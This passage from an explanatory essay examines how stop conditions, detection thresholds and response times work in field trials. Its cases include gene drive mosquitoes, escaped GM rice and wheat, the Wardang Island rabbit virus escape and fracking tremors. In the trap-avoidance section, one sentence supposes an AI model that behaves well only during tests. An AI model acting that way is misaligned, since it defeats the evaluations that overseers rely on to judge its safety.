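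A trend trigger responds to change over time, so it suits gradual deterioration in which no single reading looks alarming. It could be useful for modified mosquitoes, which laboratories breed for many generations before a field trial. In *Maintaining Quality of Candidate Strains of Transgenic Mosquitoes*, Mumford, Leach and colleagues (2018) explain that conditions such as steady temperatures and plentiful food can gradually select for insects that behave differently from wild ones. They recommend measuring a set of quality indicators at fixed intervals, partly as evidence that the colony still matches the description regulators approved.

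Short trends often arise by chance. If nothing is changing, any three readings have a one-in-six chance of running from best to worst. For five readings the chance is one in 120, but the laboratory must wait four intervals before acting, so a trend trigger is a poor defence against sudden failures or anything that multiplies quickly. A trend trigger can also miss a colony that is bad from the start and stays equally bad, so it needs to be paired with a fixed limit.

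### "Safe enough" for gene drive mosquitoes

These calculations all assume that someone has already decided what counts as harm and how much is too much. Gene drive researchers have tried to settle this before any field trial. A gene drive is a genetic construct that passes to more than the usual half of a carrier's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population from a small release. Some designs would reduce the number of malaria mosquitoes, while others would make the mosquitoes less able to transmit the parasite.

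*Toward the definition of efficacy and safety criteria* (James, Marshall and colleagues, 2020) reports on two workshops about the minimum criteria a gene drive mosquito should meet before it moves from contained testing to a field release. These criteria belong in a target product profile, a list of the properties a product must have. The US National Academies had described this tool, borrowed from drug development, as one way for gene drive researchers to set thresholds in advance.

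*A model-informed target product profile for population modification gene drives* (Mondal, Sánchez C. and Marshall, 2024) restates the numerical targets from these discussions. *Systematic identification of plausible pathways to potential harm via problem formulation* (Connolly, Mumford and colleagues, 2021) quotes the safety standard.

| Criterion | Form | What the mosquito should achieve |
|---|---|---|
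| Clinical cases of malaria | Number | A fall of 20–50% |
| Time until the effect appears | Number | Less than a year |
| Duration of the effect | Number | At least 2–3 years |
| Harm to human health | Words | No more than wild mosquitoes of the same genetic background |
| Harm to the ecosystem | Words | No more than other conventional ways of controlling mosquitoes |

These are entry criteria, but a stop condition for the trial itself would need the same decisions about harm. The criteria include numbers for the benefits but not for the harms. One likely reason is that health services already count malaria cases, whereas the possible harms have no common unit. Connolly and colleagues listed 46 ways that releasing a particular gene drive mosquito in West Africa might cause harm, from allergic reactions to bites to the loss of a species that people value. Of these, 26 involved more disease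 in people or animals.

A standard of "no more harm" needs a margin before it can serve as a threshold. If a modified mosquito is exactly as harmful as a wild one, it will still look slightly worse in about half of comparisons, however large the studies are. Researchers therefore have to specify how much worse it may be, say 10% more disease transmission, and test whether the data rule out anything beyond that. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of mosquitoes they need to test, so a very small margin may be impossible to check. Such numbers fit what Connolly and colleagues call "limits of concern", the smallest effects that are biologically relevant and large enough to cause harm.

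The two safety criteria also use different comparisons, and the one for ecosystems is probably more lenient. Conventional mosquito control includes insecticides, which can kill many other insects. A gene drive mosquito could therefore do some ecological damage and still pass, if it did no more than spraying does. That may well be reasonable in a region that would otherwise be sprayed, but less so elsewhere.

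Efficacy can be hard to judge even with numerical targets. Mondal and colleagues modelled mosquito releases in settings resembling Burkina Faso and Kenya. They chose the strictest version of each target (a 50% fall in cases for at least three years, starting within one year) because a model may overestimate how well an untested product works. Every simulated mosquito that met the duration target also met the speed target, so the speed target excluded nothing.

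They also found that success depended most on two properties: how much the drive weakens the mosquitoes that carry it, and how well the added genes block transmission to people. Researchers can measure both reliably only in the field. In one laboratory study, mosquitoes with the drive did better than those without it, which Mondal and colleagues think is unlikely in the wild. A developer would therefore need field results to show that its mosquito is ready for the field. It can use estimates from cages instead, but then it is applying the threshold to a prediction.

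The choice of indicator also limits what a trial's thresholds can do. *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive* argues that researchers must decide beforehand whether a trial will test the spread of the drive, its effect on mosquitoes or its effect on malaria. A trial in one village might measure the drive's spread well but be far too small to detect a change in malaria, so a stop condition tied to malaria cases would give very little protection. As of June 2023, none of this had been tested in practice, because no gene drive mosquito had yet reached a field trial, as James, Quemada and colleagues reported in *Requirements for market entry of gene drive-modified mosquitoes*.

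### Who should set the value

A statistician can calculate how often each threshold would cause a false stop or miss a failure, but has no special authority to decide how many false stops are worth accepting to avoid one missed failure, because that is a value judgement. The usual 5% level is a convention that many trial designers adopt without considering whether a false stop would do little harm or a great deal in their own trial.

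Developers usually know the product best and can say which thresholds would be unworkable. But they also bear much of the loss from a false stop, while other people may suffer most of the harm from a missed failure, which gives developers a reason to set the threshold too high. AI companies are in this position when they set their own capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which their policies require stronger safeguards or a halt.

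A regulator has a better claim to choose the threshold, because it answers to the public and doesn't profit from the product. It still needs to find out what the public wants protected. In a draft on gene drive insects, EFSA (2020), the European Union's food safety authority, called for assessors, decision-makers and other interested groups to define protection goals and decision criteria together. Connolly and colleagues took their protection goals from workshops held in Africa. Mondal and colleagues say the numerical targets could still change after wider consultation, so the experts' figures are best read as a first proposal.

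Consultation is hard because the errors affect people differently. Families in a village with severe malaria may lose most from a false stop, and they would also be the first to suffer if the mosquitoes turned out to be harmful. A village across the border might face the risk of harmful mosquitoes without having agreed to it. Most people would also struggle to say how many cancelled trials are as bad as one failure. It would probably work better to show them a table like the one for the headache drug, explain what each error would mean locally and ask which row they could accept.

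The regulator should then publish the two error rates along with the threshold, so that critics can work out how it weighs a missed failure against a false stop. In the headache example, if one drug in ten is harmful, a threshold of three makes sense only for someone who thinks a missed failure is between 4 and 25 times as bad as a false stop. If half the drugs are harmful, the same threshold implies a ratio between about 0.4 and 3. The regulator therefore also has to publish how likely it thought failure was before the trial began, because a cautious official who expects success and a reckless one who expects trouble could choose the same threshold.

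## How often monitoring misses a failure

The error rates in the headache example assume that staff hear about every headache. In a field trial, staff see only the insects that enter the traps or the seeds in a sample, so a failure can occur unobserved. The detection probability is the chance that monitoring registers a failure that has occurred. If it is low, even a threshold of one gives little protection.

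### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a fraction p of the female mosquitoes in an area carry a modification that no adult female should have. This fraction is the prevalence. The laboratory test recognises a modified female with probability s, its sensitivity. A female picked at random then tests positive with probability ps and negative with probability 1 − ps. If staff test n females and the results are independent, the chance that every one is negative is n of those terms multiplied together:

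chance of missing every case = (1 − ps)^n

If the prevalence is 1 in 1,000 and staff test 300 females a week with a perfect test (s = 1), the chance of missing the failure in a given week is 0.999^300, or 74%. After ten weeks they have tested 3,000 females, and the chance of having found nothing is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. If the test misses one modified female in five, these chances rise to 79% and 9%.

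| Prevalence | Missed in one week (300 tested) | Missed over ten weeks (3,000 tested) | Weeks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | Almost never | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 74% | 100 |

The same formula, solved for p, shows what prevalence a clean record rules out. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If n specimens all test negative, the data therefore rule out a prevalence above 3/n at the 95% level. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With an imperfect test of sensitivity s, the limit is 3/(ns). A week in which 300 females all test negative rules out a prevalence above 1 in 100, but is only weak evidence against a prevalence of 1 in 1,000.

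How much a clean record should reassure a regulator also depends on how likely the regulator thought failure was at the start. If it initially saw a 10% chance of a failure with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, one clean week should lower that only to about 7.6%, and ten clean weeks to about 0.5%.

These figures assume the prevalence stays the same. A growing failure is easier to find, but it is also larger when someone finds it. If the prevalence starts at 1 in 1,000 and doubles every week, staff who test 300 females a week have about a 99% chance of finding at least one case within four weeks. By then the prevalence is 8 in 1,000.

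Testing more specimens also produces more false alarms. If the test wrongly flags one ordinary female in 1,000, about 26% of weeks with no failure will still have a positive result. Staff can confirm each positive with a second, more specific test, though they may also get used to dismissing positives.

### Failures that cluster or avoid the traps

The formula treats each specimen as a separate random draw from the whole population. Suppose instead that the trial area has 100 sites with equal numbers of mosquitoes, and that all the modified females come from one polluted pool at one site. If one female in ten is modified at that site and none are at the other 99, the overall prevalence is still 1 in 1,000.

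If staff trap at 30 of the 100 sites and test ten females from each, they still test 300 a week. There is a 70% chance that none of their traps is at the affected site. Even if one is, there is a 35% chance that all ten females from that site will be normal. The chance of missing the failure in one week is about 80%, slightly worse than the 74% in the original example.

After ten weeks, the chance of a miss is still about 70% if the traps stay at the same 30 sites, because the later weeks only add mosquitoes from those sites. It falls to about 11% if staff choose 30 new sites at random every week. Both plans test 3,000 females, so a permit that specifies only the number of specimens allows either.

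Clustering can also make survivors easier to detect if staff know where to look. Traps near sewage works are more likely than randomly placed traps to catch a female that survived because of tetracycline. But catching none there doesn't rule out survivors elsewhere, so a good plan probably needs some traps of each kind.

Trap avoidance is worse than clustering because more sampling may not overcome it. If a modified female is half as likely as a wild one to enter a trap, modified females will be about half as common in the catch as in the field, and the chance of a miss over ten weeks rises from 5% to 22%. If modified females never enter the traps, staff will miss them no matter how many mosquitoes they test. An AI model that behaved well only during tests would pose the same problem.

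An inspector can measure some of this. If she secretly adds 20 modified specimens to a batch and the laboratory reports 16, the laboratory's sensitivity is roughly 80%. She can check the traps by releasing marked wild females and counting how many are caught, although these may not behave like modified ones. Without such checks, s is an assumption, often supplied by the permit holder.

### What a gene drive would require

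These problems are much larger for a gene drive, which can spread far beyond the release site. *Monitoring Needs for Gene Drive Mosquito Projects* (Rašić, Lobo and colleagues, 2022) lists 14 things to monitor for gene drives in *Anopheles*, the mosquitoes that transmit malaria. Malaria itself is the only one rated high priority at every stage for both main types of drive, suppression (fewer mosquitoes) and replacement (mosquitoes less able to spread malaria).

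Before a release, staff need baseline measurements of how mosquito numbers change with the seasons, how far the insects travel and which other local species transmit malaria. They also have to look for natural variants of the DNA sequence that the drive targets, since some may make a mosquito resistant. During the release, they track the drive's frequency, any resistance and any spread outside the site. If the drive carries a gene that blocks the parasite, they must check that the gene still works. Most of this monitoring continues after the release, when staff also check whether other species move in as the mosquito population shrinks.

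The lower the acceptable level of resistance, the more mosquitoes staff must test. Modelling cited by Rašić and colleagues suggests that a replacement programme can tolerate resistant variants that make up less than about 1% of the gene copies in a population before release. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher share takes 300 copies with no resistant variants, or about 150 mosquitoes, because each carries two copies. A suppression drive can tolerate less resistance, because resistant mosquitoes have a strong advantage over those the drive weakens, so resistance can spread quickly. If the acceptable share were 1 in 10,000, staff would need to test about 15,000 mosquitoes from each population.

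It is also unclear where the traps should go. During the trials of *Wolbachia* mosquitoes in Queensland, Australia, researchers used about one egg trap for every two houses and one adult trap for every 30 to 45. They sometimes found the bacterium across a major highway from one release site and more than a kilometre from the other, which suggested that a few mosquitoes had travelled over 20 times the average distance. *Anopheles* disperse farther than the *Aedes* mosquitoes in those trials, so Rašić and colleagues want monitoring to include places such as seaports and airports, from which people could carry *Anopheles* a long way.

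Nobody has established how many traps monitoring would need or how often staff should empty them. Rašić and colleagues illustrate this problem by simulating 128 partly separate mosquito populations.

| Traps among the 128 populations | Populations invaded before the first detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 5 | 56 |
| 9 | 46 |
| 15 | 9 |

With a single trap, the drive has reached 79% of the populations by the time it is detected. These results come from an illustration and do not show that 15 traps would be enough in a real landscape. Chance may explain why going from five traps to nine helped so little. Rašić and colleagues leave the best trap density, placement and sampling frequency to future modelling.

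They expect monitoring of drives that can spread widely to cost more than research, development and deployment together. They give no budget, so this is only an informed expectation, but the reasons are fairly convincing. A developer designs the mosquito once and may need only a small release, after which the insects spread the drive without further expense. Monitoring has to continue, and it has to cover everywhere the insects might go. Even after a suppression drive eliminates a local population, mosquitoes from elsewhere may recolonise the area, and resistance becomes more likely over time.

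Spending on monitoring may not lead to control. Researchers tracked the invasions of *Anopheles stephensi* in the Horn of Africa and *Aedes aegypti* in California. According to Rašić and colleagues, this work documented both invasions and used genetics to reconstruct their history, but it led to neither control nor elimination.

### Rice that surfaced after its trials

Two American cases show that a failure can go unnoticed for years after a trial ends, even with crops, which would seem easier to monitor than mosquitoes. The first involved LibertyLink 601, a rice that tolerates the herbicide glufosinate. In *Genetically Engineered Rice*, Endres and Gardner (2006) date its first field trial to December 1998 in Puerto Rico. Trials followed in four southern states, and the last took place in 2001. The developer, Aventis CropScience, never asked for permission to sell the rice, and Bayer later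 bought the company.

In January 2006 Riceland Foods, a farmers' cooperative, found traces of genetically engineered DNA in long-grain rice from the 2005 harvest. The amounts were too small for a laboratory to identify the source. Riceland first assumed the DNA came from fragments of modified maize or soya left in shared transport, a reasonable guess because American farmers grew both crops widely. It collected more samples in May, and a significant number tested positive for Bayer's trait. Bayer then identified the rice as LibertyLink 601.

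The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) learned of the find on July 31 and announced it on August 18. The first positive test came more than four years after the last trial, and the report reached the USDA about half a year later. Japan banned American long-grain rice, and the European Union's testing rules effectively ended its rice trade with the United States, although the authorities found no danger to health.

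The US Department of Agriculture spent more than 8,500 staff hours on its investigation, according to the summary reproduced in SeedQuest's *USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service concludes genetically engineered rice investigation* (2007). Investigators tested 396 samples from 57 rice varieties and found LibertyLink 601 in only one variety, Cheniere. A research station in Crowley, Louisiana, had grown both at the same time between 1999 and 2001, but investigators couldn't establish how the modified rice got into Cheniere. The department took no enforcement action against Bayer because it lacked evidence.

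Endres and Gardner list several possible ways the modified rice could have mixed with ordinary rice. Pollen drifting between fields is unlikely because rice mostly pollinates itself. A modified volunteer (a plant that sprouts from leftover seed) could have crossed with ordinary rice in the same field, birds or floodwater could have moved grain, or someone could have accidentally mixed seed during processing.

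The finding that only Cheniere contained LibertyLink 601 is somewhat uncertain because the samples averaged only about seven per variety. If one in ten seed lots of another variety had been contaminated, seven lots picked at random would all have been clean 48% of the time. Seven samples would be more likely to detect contamination that began in foundation seed, the stock from which growers multiply a variety, because it would reach many of the lots. Cheniere's foundation seed did test positive. Endres and Gardner suggest regular audits of foundation seed, where one failure can spread to many farms.

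A negative result also depends on the smallest amount a laboratory will report. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Update importer restrictions regarding LLRICE601* (2007) stated that the modified rice "was not detected at the reporting level" in checks of imports. That wording is better than saying the rice was absent, because traces below the reporting level could have been present.

### Wheat in an Oregon field

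In spring 2013, a farmer in eastern Oregon sprayed a field with the herbicide glyphosate to clear it for planting, and some wheat plants survived. He sent samples to Oregon State University, where a scientist found signs of genetic modification and alerted USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) on May 3. Laboratory tests identified the plants as a Monsanto wheat that no regulator had approved for commercial planting. *Unapproved Genetically Modified Wheat Discovered in Oregon and Montana* (Cowan, 2014) reports that Monsanto had tested this wheat in about 100 field trials across 16 states between 1998 and 2005. APHIS had approved trials in Oregon in 2001, but not in this field. The farmer found the plants about eight years after the last of Monsanto's trials and twelve years after the Oregon approval.

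The farmer sprayed the whole field, which in effect tested every plant in it, and the survivors were easy to see. A sampling plan would have found the survivors only if it had included one of those few plants, in a field of 80 acres according to Cowan and 123 acres according to APHIS's *Investigation of GE Volunteer Wheat Plants in Oregon Continues*.

APHIS conducted 291 interviews over ten months. In its closing statement, it called the find an apparently isolated incident. The statement appears in *USDA investigates Roundup Ready GM wheat found growing in Montana* (2014), a page from GMWatch, which campaigns against modified crops. Investigators established that the plants were not a commercial variety and that their genetics were typical of a breeding programme. They found no modified wheat in commerce, but could not determine how the plants had reached the field. Their report was 12,842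 pages long, according to Agri-Pulse's *USDA stumped in probe into unauthorized GE wheat found in Oregon*.

More than 100 samples from businesses that had traded the same seed or bought the farmer's grain all tested negative, which is part of the evidence that the wheat had not entered commerce. If the samples were independent, they rule out contamination at more than about 3% of such businesses. That is good evidence about the farm's suppliers and customers, but much weaker evidence about American wheat as a whole.

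The test also had a detection limit. USDA found that it could reliably detect the trait only if at least one kernel in 200 carried it. Suppose an inspector wants to find modified wheat at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and grinds 3,000 kernels into a single sample. On average three will be modified, which is well below the limit, so the result may be negative. If she instead divides the same kernels into 15 batches of 200 and runs the same test on each, a single modified kernel is enough to make a batch positive, and the chance of missing the failure falls to about 5%.

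APHIS validated this test only in June 2013, after the discovery, so nobody could have used the validated version to check for escapes during the trials. After the rice case, Endres and Gardner had argued that for every variety developers try in the field, they should submit a detection test for approval in advance.

In July 2014 Monsanto told APHIS about more modified wheat, at a research centre in Huntley, Montana, where it had run trials from 2000 to 2003. This was 11 years after the last trials, but unlike the Oregon plants, these were growing near the original plots. APHIS's *Warning Letter* (2016) concluded that the centre had failed to meet the standards for such trials. The Montana plants were genetically different enough from the Oregon plants that APHIS ruled them out as the source. World Grain's *USDA closes fact finding into bioengineered wheat* reports a third find, in Washington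 State. The Oregon plants may have been isolated in that they had no known connection to other wheat, but they were not the only modified wheat to outlast its trials.

Official inspections were poorly suited to catching any of this. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that USDA selected about a third of the trials under its simpler "notification" procedure for inspection between 2005 and 2007. The Montana wheat trials used this procedure. Inspectors read records, looked at the site and interviewed staff. They did not routinely test the surrounding plants for modified genes, because the department lacked the resources to develop the methods.

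These inspections found breaches in 17 of 754 cases, or about 2%. Most growers may have followed the rules, but this rate doesn't measure how often genes escaped if inspectors weren't testing for them. GAO counted six unauthorised releases into the food or feed supply, or into crops meant for it, between 2000 and 2008. Third parties found four by testing, a developer found one, and a USDA inspection found one. Nobody can calculate a detection probability from these cases, because the total number of unauthorised releases into the environment is unknown, according to GAO.

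### The smallest failure a permit can detect

A permit should therefore state the smallest failure that its monitoring can detect, and how soon. For the mosquitoes in the first example, it could read: "If at least 1 in 1,000 adult females in the trial area are modified, monitoring will have a 95% chance of detecting one within ten weeks." Oxitec's duty to sample every week is much less informative without such a figure, because a weekly sample could contain 20 mosquitoes or 2,000.

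*Monitoring of LMOs released into the environment* (2012), the Convention on Biological Diversity's draft guidance on living modified organisms, bases the choice of monitoring methods partly on the sensitivity needed to detect a harmful effect at the scale of the release. It also asks planners to consider how long to monitor and how large a change should lead to action, but it doesn't ask them to combine these into one statement that an outsider could check.

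Such a statement depends on assumptions that the permit should list beside it, including the number of specimens, how staff choose the sites and the sensitivity of the test. If bad weather cuts the catch from 300 females a week to 40, the ten weeks become 75. If nobody knows how readily modified females enter the traps, the figure should be a range, which may be wide. This uncertainty exists whether or not the permit mentions it, though companies could object that stating it makes their monitoring look worse than it is. A company can narrow the range by testing its traps before the trial.

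How long monitoring lasts matters as much as its size. After the Oregon case, APHIS planned to check some of the wheat trials planted in 2012 and 2013 for volunteer plants. One or two years of checks may catch most of them, but the Montana plants appeared after 11 years. Inspecting every old plot for a decade would be excessive, but a permit can state when monitoring ends and that nobody is likely to detect a later failure except by luck.

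The regulator can then compare the smallest failure that monitoring would detect with the smallest one that would matter. If modified females at 1 in 10,000 would be a serious problem, the company has to test 3,000 a week to meet the ten-week deadline. If it can't catch that many, the regulator should require a smaller release or stronger physical limits, because the stop condition probably won't trigger in time.

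## When stopping comes too late

Even a sensitive trigger is useless if the halt takes effect after the harm has become unavoidable. The moment after which halting an activity no longer prevents the harm is its point of no return. If every time runs from the moment the failure begins, a stop condition works only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to the point of no return

Response time includes the time an action takes to work. A company that samples every week and decides within a day will still be too late if it needs two months to clear a site and the organism takes only one month to leave.

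The point of no return also depends on what the permit requires people to do. If the permit only bans further releases, an organism that spreads by itself may pass that point on the day of the first release. If the permit also requires staff to spray every breeding site within ten kilometres, they can still stop the organism until it spreads farther than that.

### Organisms that fade and organisms that spread

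Oxitec's OX5034 mosquito is self-limiting, which makes it easy to stop a release in time. The gene should die out once releases end, without any further intervention.

A gene drive can do the reverse. Suppose a mosquito inherits one copy of a drive with a 90% conversion rate, meaning that the drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome in 90% of the cells that become eggs or sperm. All the eggs or sperm from those cells carry the drive, as do half of those from the other cells, so the mosquito passes it to 95% of its offspring. In a population of stable size, each mosquito leaves two surviving offspring on average. While the drive is rare, nearly every carrier mates with a mosquito that lacks it, so if the drive does its carriers no harm, each one leaves an average of 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 new carriers.

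After n generations the drive is 1.9^n times as common. Growing a hundredfold, from 1 in 10,000 copies of the gene to 1 in 100, takes ln 100 / ln 1.9, or about 7.2 generations. Growth slows once carriers start to mate with each other, but the drive still passes half of all copies within another seven generations.

This growth determines how low the threshold must be. Suppose spraying can still eliminate the drive while it is rarer than 1 in 100, and that deciding and spraying together take three generations. The drive becomes almost seven times as common in that time (1.9³ ≈ 6.9), so the threshold can be no higher than about 1 in 690. By the rule of three, staff must then test about 1,000 mosquitoes in a generation to have a 95% chance of finding the drive at that level. If the decision takes two generations longer, the threshold falls to about 1 in 2,500 and the sample rises to about 3,700.

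Some gene drives are easier to stop than others. *Core commitments for field trials of gene drive organisms* (Long, Alphey and colleagues, 2020), a statement by more than 40 researchers, distinguishes drives by how they spread. Self-limiting drives spread or persist only for a short time. High-threshold drives spread only where they already make up more than about half of the population, so a few strays in a neighbouring valley should die out. Low-threshold drives, like the one in the example, can spread from a small release.

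With a high-threshold drive, staff can therefore watch for a rough number that marks the point of no return, but a low-threshold drive has no such number. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (James, Collins and colleagues, 2018) reports that modelling suggests even a few released mosquitoes could establish the modification in a wild population, where it could persist indefinitely. These are predictions, but a virus once escaped from a carefully planned island trial in Australia, and the dates show how the plan fell behind.

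### The rabbits of Wardang Island

Rabbits are a serious pest in Australia, where they strip pasture and native plants. By the early 1990s, rabbit calicivirus looked like a promising way to control them. It causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease, which kills most adult rabbits within about two days. After laboratory tests found no infection in other animals, the governments of Australia and New Zealand agreed to field trials on Wardang Island, off South Australia. Cooke and Fenner (2002) describe the quarantine there in detail in *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease and the biological control of wild rabbits*.

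Researchers built ten one-hectare sites around natural warrens, each behind two rabbit-proof fences, inside a 50-hectare enclosure with an electrified outer fence. They kept a 300-metre strip around the enclosure free of rabbits. Staff changed their clothes and footwear at the barriers, treated the rabbits and burrows with insecticide, and set baited traps for flies. Every experimental rabbit wore a radio collar so that staff could find its body, even underground, and remove it within a day.

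The indicator was a set of "sentinel" sites, which held uninfected rabbits kept for later experiments. A case among them would show that the virus had crossed the fences. The researchers also had a contingency plan for an escape, which was to poison rabbits and rip up burrows on the island. For the mainland, they had agreed a programme called Operation Garter with the South Australian government.

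The trial began in March 1995. The dates below come from Cooke and Fenner and from Meat & Livestock Australia's *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island* (1996), a summary of research by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July | The virus appears in a sentinel site; staff kill the rabbits at all three affected sites and delay further experiments |
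| Mid-August | A new experiment causes no spread |
| 13 September | Another experiment begins |
| 18–20 September | Warm weather increases insect activity, and the virus probably reaches more sentinel sites |
| 22 September | Staff find infected rabbits in sentinel sites |
| 24 September | Traps just outside the quarantine area catch blowflies that later test positive |
| 29 September | Staff find an infected rabbit outside the quarantine area |
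| 12 October | Searchers find an infected rabbit at Point Pearce, on the mainland about 5 km away |
| 19 October | The last case occurs on the island |
| 26–28 October | Infected rabbits turn up near Blinman and at Yunta, 390 and 360 km from Point Pearce |
| Early November | The authorities abandon further plans to stop the spread |

Staff detected the virus quickly, within two to four days if it reached the sentinel sites during the warm spell. Clearing the island took much longer, and the last case came 27 days after the sentinel detection. Models of insect movement suggest that the wind could have carried flies from the island to inland South Australia between 12 and 14 October. If the virus escaped then, the clean-up finished five to seven days too late. The rate of spread and the ages of the surviving rabbits suggest that the virus reached the inland at some time in the first two weeks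 of October, so the gap may have been wider.

If staff had immediately tested the blowflies from the traps on 24 September, they would have known five days sooner that the virus might be outside the fence, and they were late by about that long. Even then, they might not have been able to stop it. The test detects the virus's genetic material but cannot tell whether the virus is still infectious, and poisoning could not remove flies that were already carrying it.

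Operation Garter probably started in the wrong place. The virus from Yunta was genetically identical to samples from the island but differed slightly from the strain at Point Pearce. Meat & Livestock Australia says the simplest explanation is that the virus travelled directly from the island to Yunta. If so, killing every rabbit at Point Pearce would not have prevented the inland outbreak, which nobody noticed until about two weeks after the virus arrived.

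The July halt is the more useful lesson for someone drafting a restart condition. Staff confirmed that the virus had spread no further than the sentinel case, and they tightened precautions against scavenging birds because they suspected a raven. A clean experiment in August seemed to confirm the diagnosis. But August is winter in South Australia, and bushflies do not survive the winter on that coast, so the experiment gave little evidence of what would happen when the flies returned in spring. A better restart condition would have required evidence from a warm month, or barred experiments once the flies were back.

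By suppressing insects, the researchers made the island trials safer but learned little about how the virus would spread through insects, its main carriers. Across all the trials, 14 inoculated rabbits infected only 13 others, which suggested that the virus spread rather poorly by contact. On the mainland, it later advanced by more than 50 km a week in spring and autumn, far faster than rabbits move.

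Much of the outcome was what the governments wanted. Mutze, Cooke and Alexander (1998), in *The Initial Impact of Rabbit Hemorrhagic Disease on European Rabbit Populations*, found that rabbit numbers at a study site in the Flinders Ranges fell by 95% in November 1995. CSIRO's *Rabbit calicivirus* gives 1998 as the planned year of release, but the authorities approved the release in September 1996, when the virus was already widespread.

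O'Brien and Thomas (1998), in *Rabbit calicivirus*, report that 78% of the 472 public submissions supported release and 9% opposed it, and that the rabbit meat industry virtually ceased after the escape. By the time of the consultation, a refusal could no longer have removed the virus, so the opponents had no real chance of getting what they asked for. If the virus had infected a native animal, the same events would have been a disaster.

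### Tremors after the pumps stop

Stopping can also come too late when no living thing is spreading. In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, a company pumps fluid into rock at high pressure to open cracks and release gas. The pressure can make a nearby fault slip. After pumping stops, the pressure can keep moving through the rock and cause a tremor, known as a "trailing event".

The United Kingdom used a traffic-light rule to control this risk. A tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more during fracking was a red light, and the company had to pause. People rarely feel a tremor that weak, so the rule looked very cautious. Cuadrilla first worked under it in 2018 at Preston New Road, near Blackpool. *Cuadrilla's fracking data released* (2019), a report by DrillOrDrop, a news site on the onshore oil and gas industry, shows that the company stopped fracking early four times because of tremors above the limit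 and completed only two of its 41 planned stages.

Different rules applied to trailing events, the tremors that come after pumping stops. DeSmog's *Who Decides When Fracking Starts and Stops After an 'Earthquake'?* (2018) reports that after a tremor of magnitude 0.8 in October 2018, Cuadrilla argued that it was "not a red incident" because the company had not been pumping at the time. The regulator, the Oil & Gas Authority, still expected a pause. In its statement on minor seismic events recorded in Preston New Road area, it explained that the pause gave both sides time to check whether a tremor was in line with the company's approved plan. Under that plan, as DrillOrDrop (2018) sets out, Cuadrilla could restart after a trailing event of 0.5 or more once it had checked the well, reported the event and, if the ground motion exceeded 15 mm per second, taken steps to reduce it.

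Cuadrilla began fracking a second well on 15 August 2019. On the evening of 21 August, after the day's pumping had ended, instruments recorded a magnitude 1.55 tremor. Cuadrilla's *Statement on Micro Seismicity* (2019) compared the ground motion to a large bag of shopping dropping to the floor and announced an 18-hour pause. On the morning of 26 August, a magnitude 2.9 tremor, the strongest that fracking had caused in the country, shook the area. People as far away as Preston and Chorley reported feeling it, according to DrillOrDrop's *Fracking suspended after 2.9ML tremor* (2019), and there were reports of damage to homes.

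The red light had never come on at this well. DrillOrDrop's *Cuadrilla fracking suspension to continue during investigation* (2019) states that instruments recorded no tremor of more than 0.5 while Cuadrilla was fracking there. Yet the Oil & Gas Authority's *Hydraulic fracturing at Preston New Road suspended* (2019) counts nine tremors above 0.5 during operations at the well up to 28 August. Together, these statements imply that all nine came when the pumps were off. The indicator was sensitive enough, but the rule counted only tremors that occurred during pumping.

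Verdon and Bommer (2020), in *Green, yellow, red, or out of the blue?*, identify two assumptions behind traffic-light rules. The first is that tremors grow fairly gradually, so a company sees small ones before a large one. The second is that tremors do not become much stronger after pumping stops. The second assumption failed badly at Preston New Road, where magnitudes rose from below 0.5 during pumping to 2.9 afterwards. Magnitude is logarithmic, with each whole unit meaning ten times the ground motion on a seismometer, so this was an increase of more than 250 times.

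A regulator can allow for this growth when it sets the threshold, much as it can for a gene drive. If the strongest acceptable tremor has a magnitude of 2, and tremors may grow by 1.5 after the pumps stop, the red light should be at 0.5. If they may grow by 2.4, as they did here, it should be at −0.4. Instruments can register tremors that small, but fracking may cause so many of them that the company could hardly work, in which case the site is unsuitable.

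Counting trailing events would have been a simpler fix. The tremor of 21 August would then have triggered a red light five days before the large one. Whether that would have prevented the large tremor depends on the restart condition and on how much of the pressure was already in the rock, which is hard to determine during an 18-hour pause.

Before August, the industry had been asking for a limit higher than 0.5. That would have been even less useful at the second well, where the 0.5 limit had never caused pumping to stop. Smaller injections weren't a reliable safeguard either. DrillOrDrop's *Cuadrilla fracked seven times before record-breaking tremor* (2019) reports that Cuadrilla had fracked only seven times at the well, with less fluid and a lower pumping rate than its permit allowed.

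The regulator suspended fracking within hours of the 2.9 tremor, but this could only prevent further tremors. On 30 August it asked Cuadrilla for extensive data and analysis, and it kept the suspension in place while it considered whether the company's plan was still adequate (Oil & Gas Authority, *Hydraulic fracturing operations remain suspended*).

### Preparing the response before the trial

One way to deal with late stopping is to expose the environment in steps and prepare the response before each step. The World Health Organization's framework for testing modified mosquitoes, which James and colleagues summarise, has four phases. Phase 1 takes place in laboratories and insect-rearing rooms. Phase 2 is a small field trial with physical or ecological confinement. Phase 3 is a series of open releases of increasing size and duration, and Phase 4 is routine use with continued monitoring.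 Developers need satisfactory results from one phase before starting the next.

A trial of a self-limiting mosquito can be stopped effectively at any phase. A low-threshold drive could establish itself permanently from its first small release, and stopping the trial after that would not remove it. James and colleagues therefore treat the end of laboratory testing as a major decision point, as it is for biological control agents such as the rabbit virus. The drawback is that regulators must make their most important decision before they have any field data.

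Long and colleagues try to keep the field trial reversible. Their commitments cover drives designed to stay local. Drives that could spread widely are covered only if the site is ecologically isolated, such as an island farther from land than the organism can travel, or if the drive targets a genetic variant found only in the local population. They class any other release of a wide-spreading drive as an open release, which needs stricter standards.

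They also want developers to settle several things before a confined trial starts:

- the triggers and the response to each of them
- stocks of pesticide or other control agents, and enough trained people to use them across the whole community
- a monitoring system that can detect spread into neighbouring populations early
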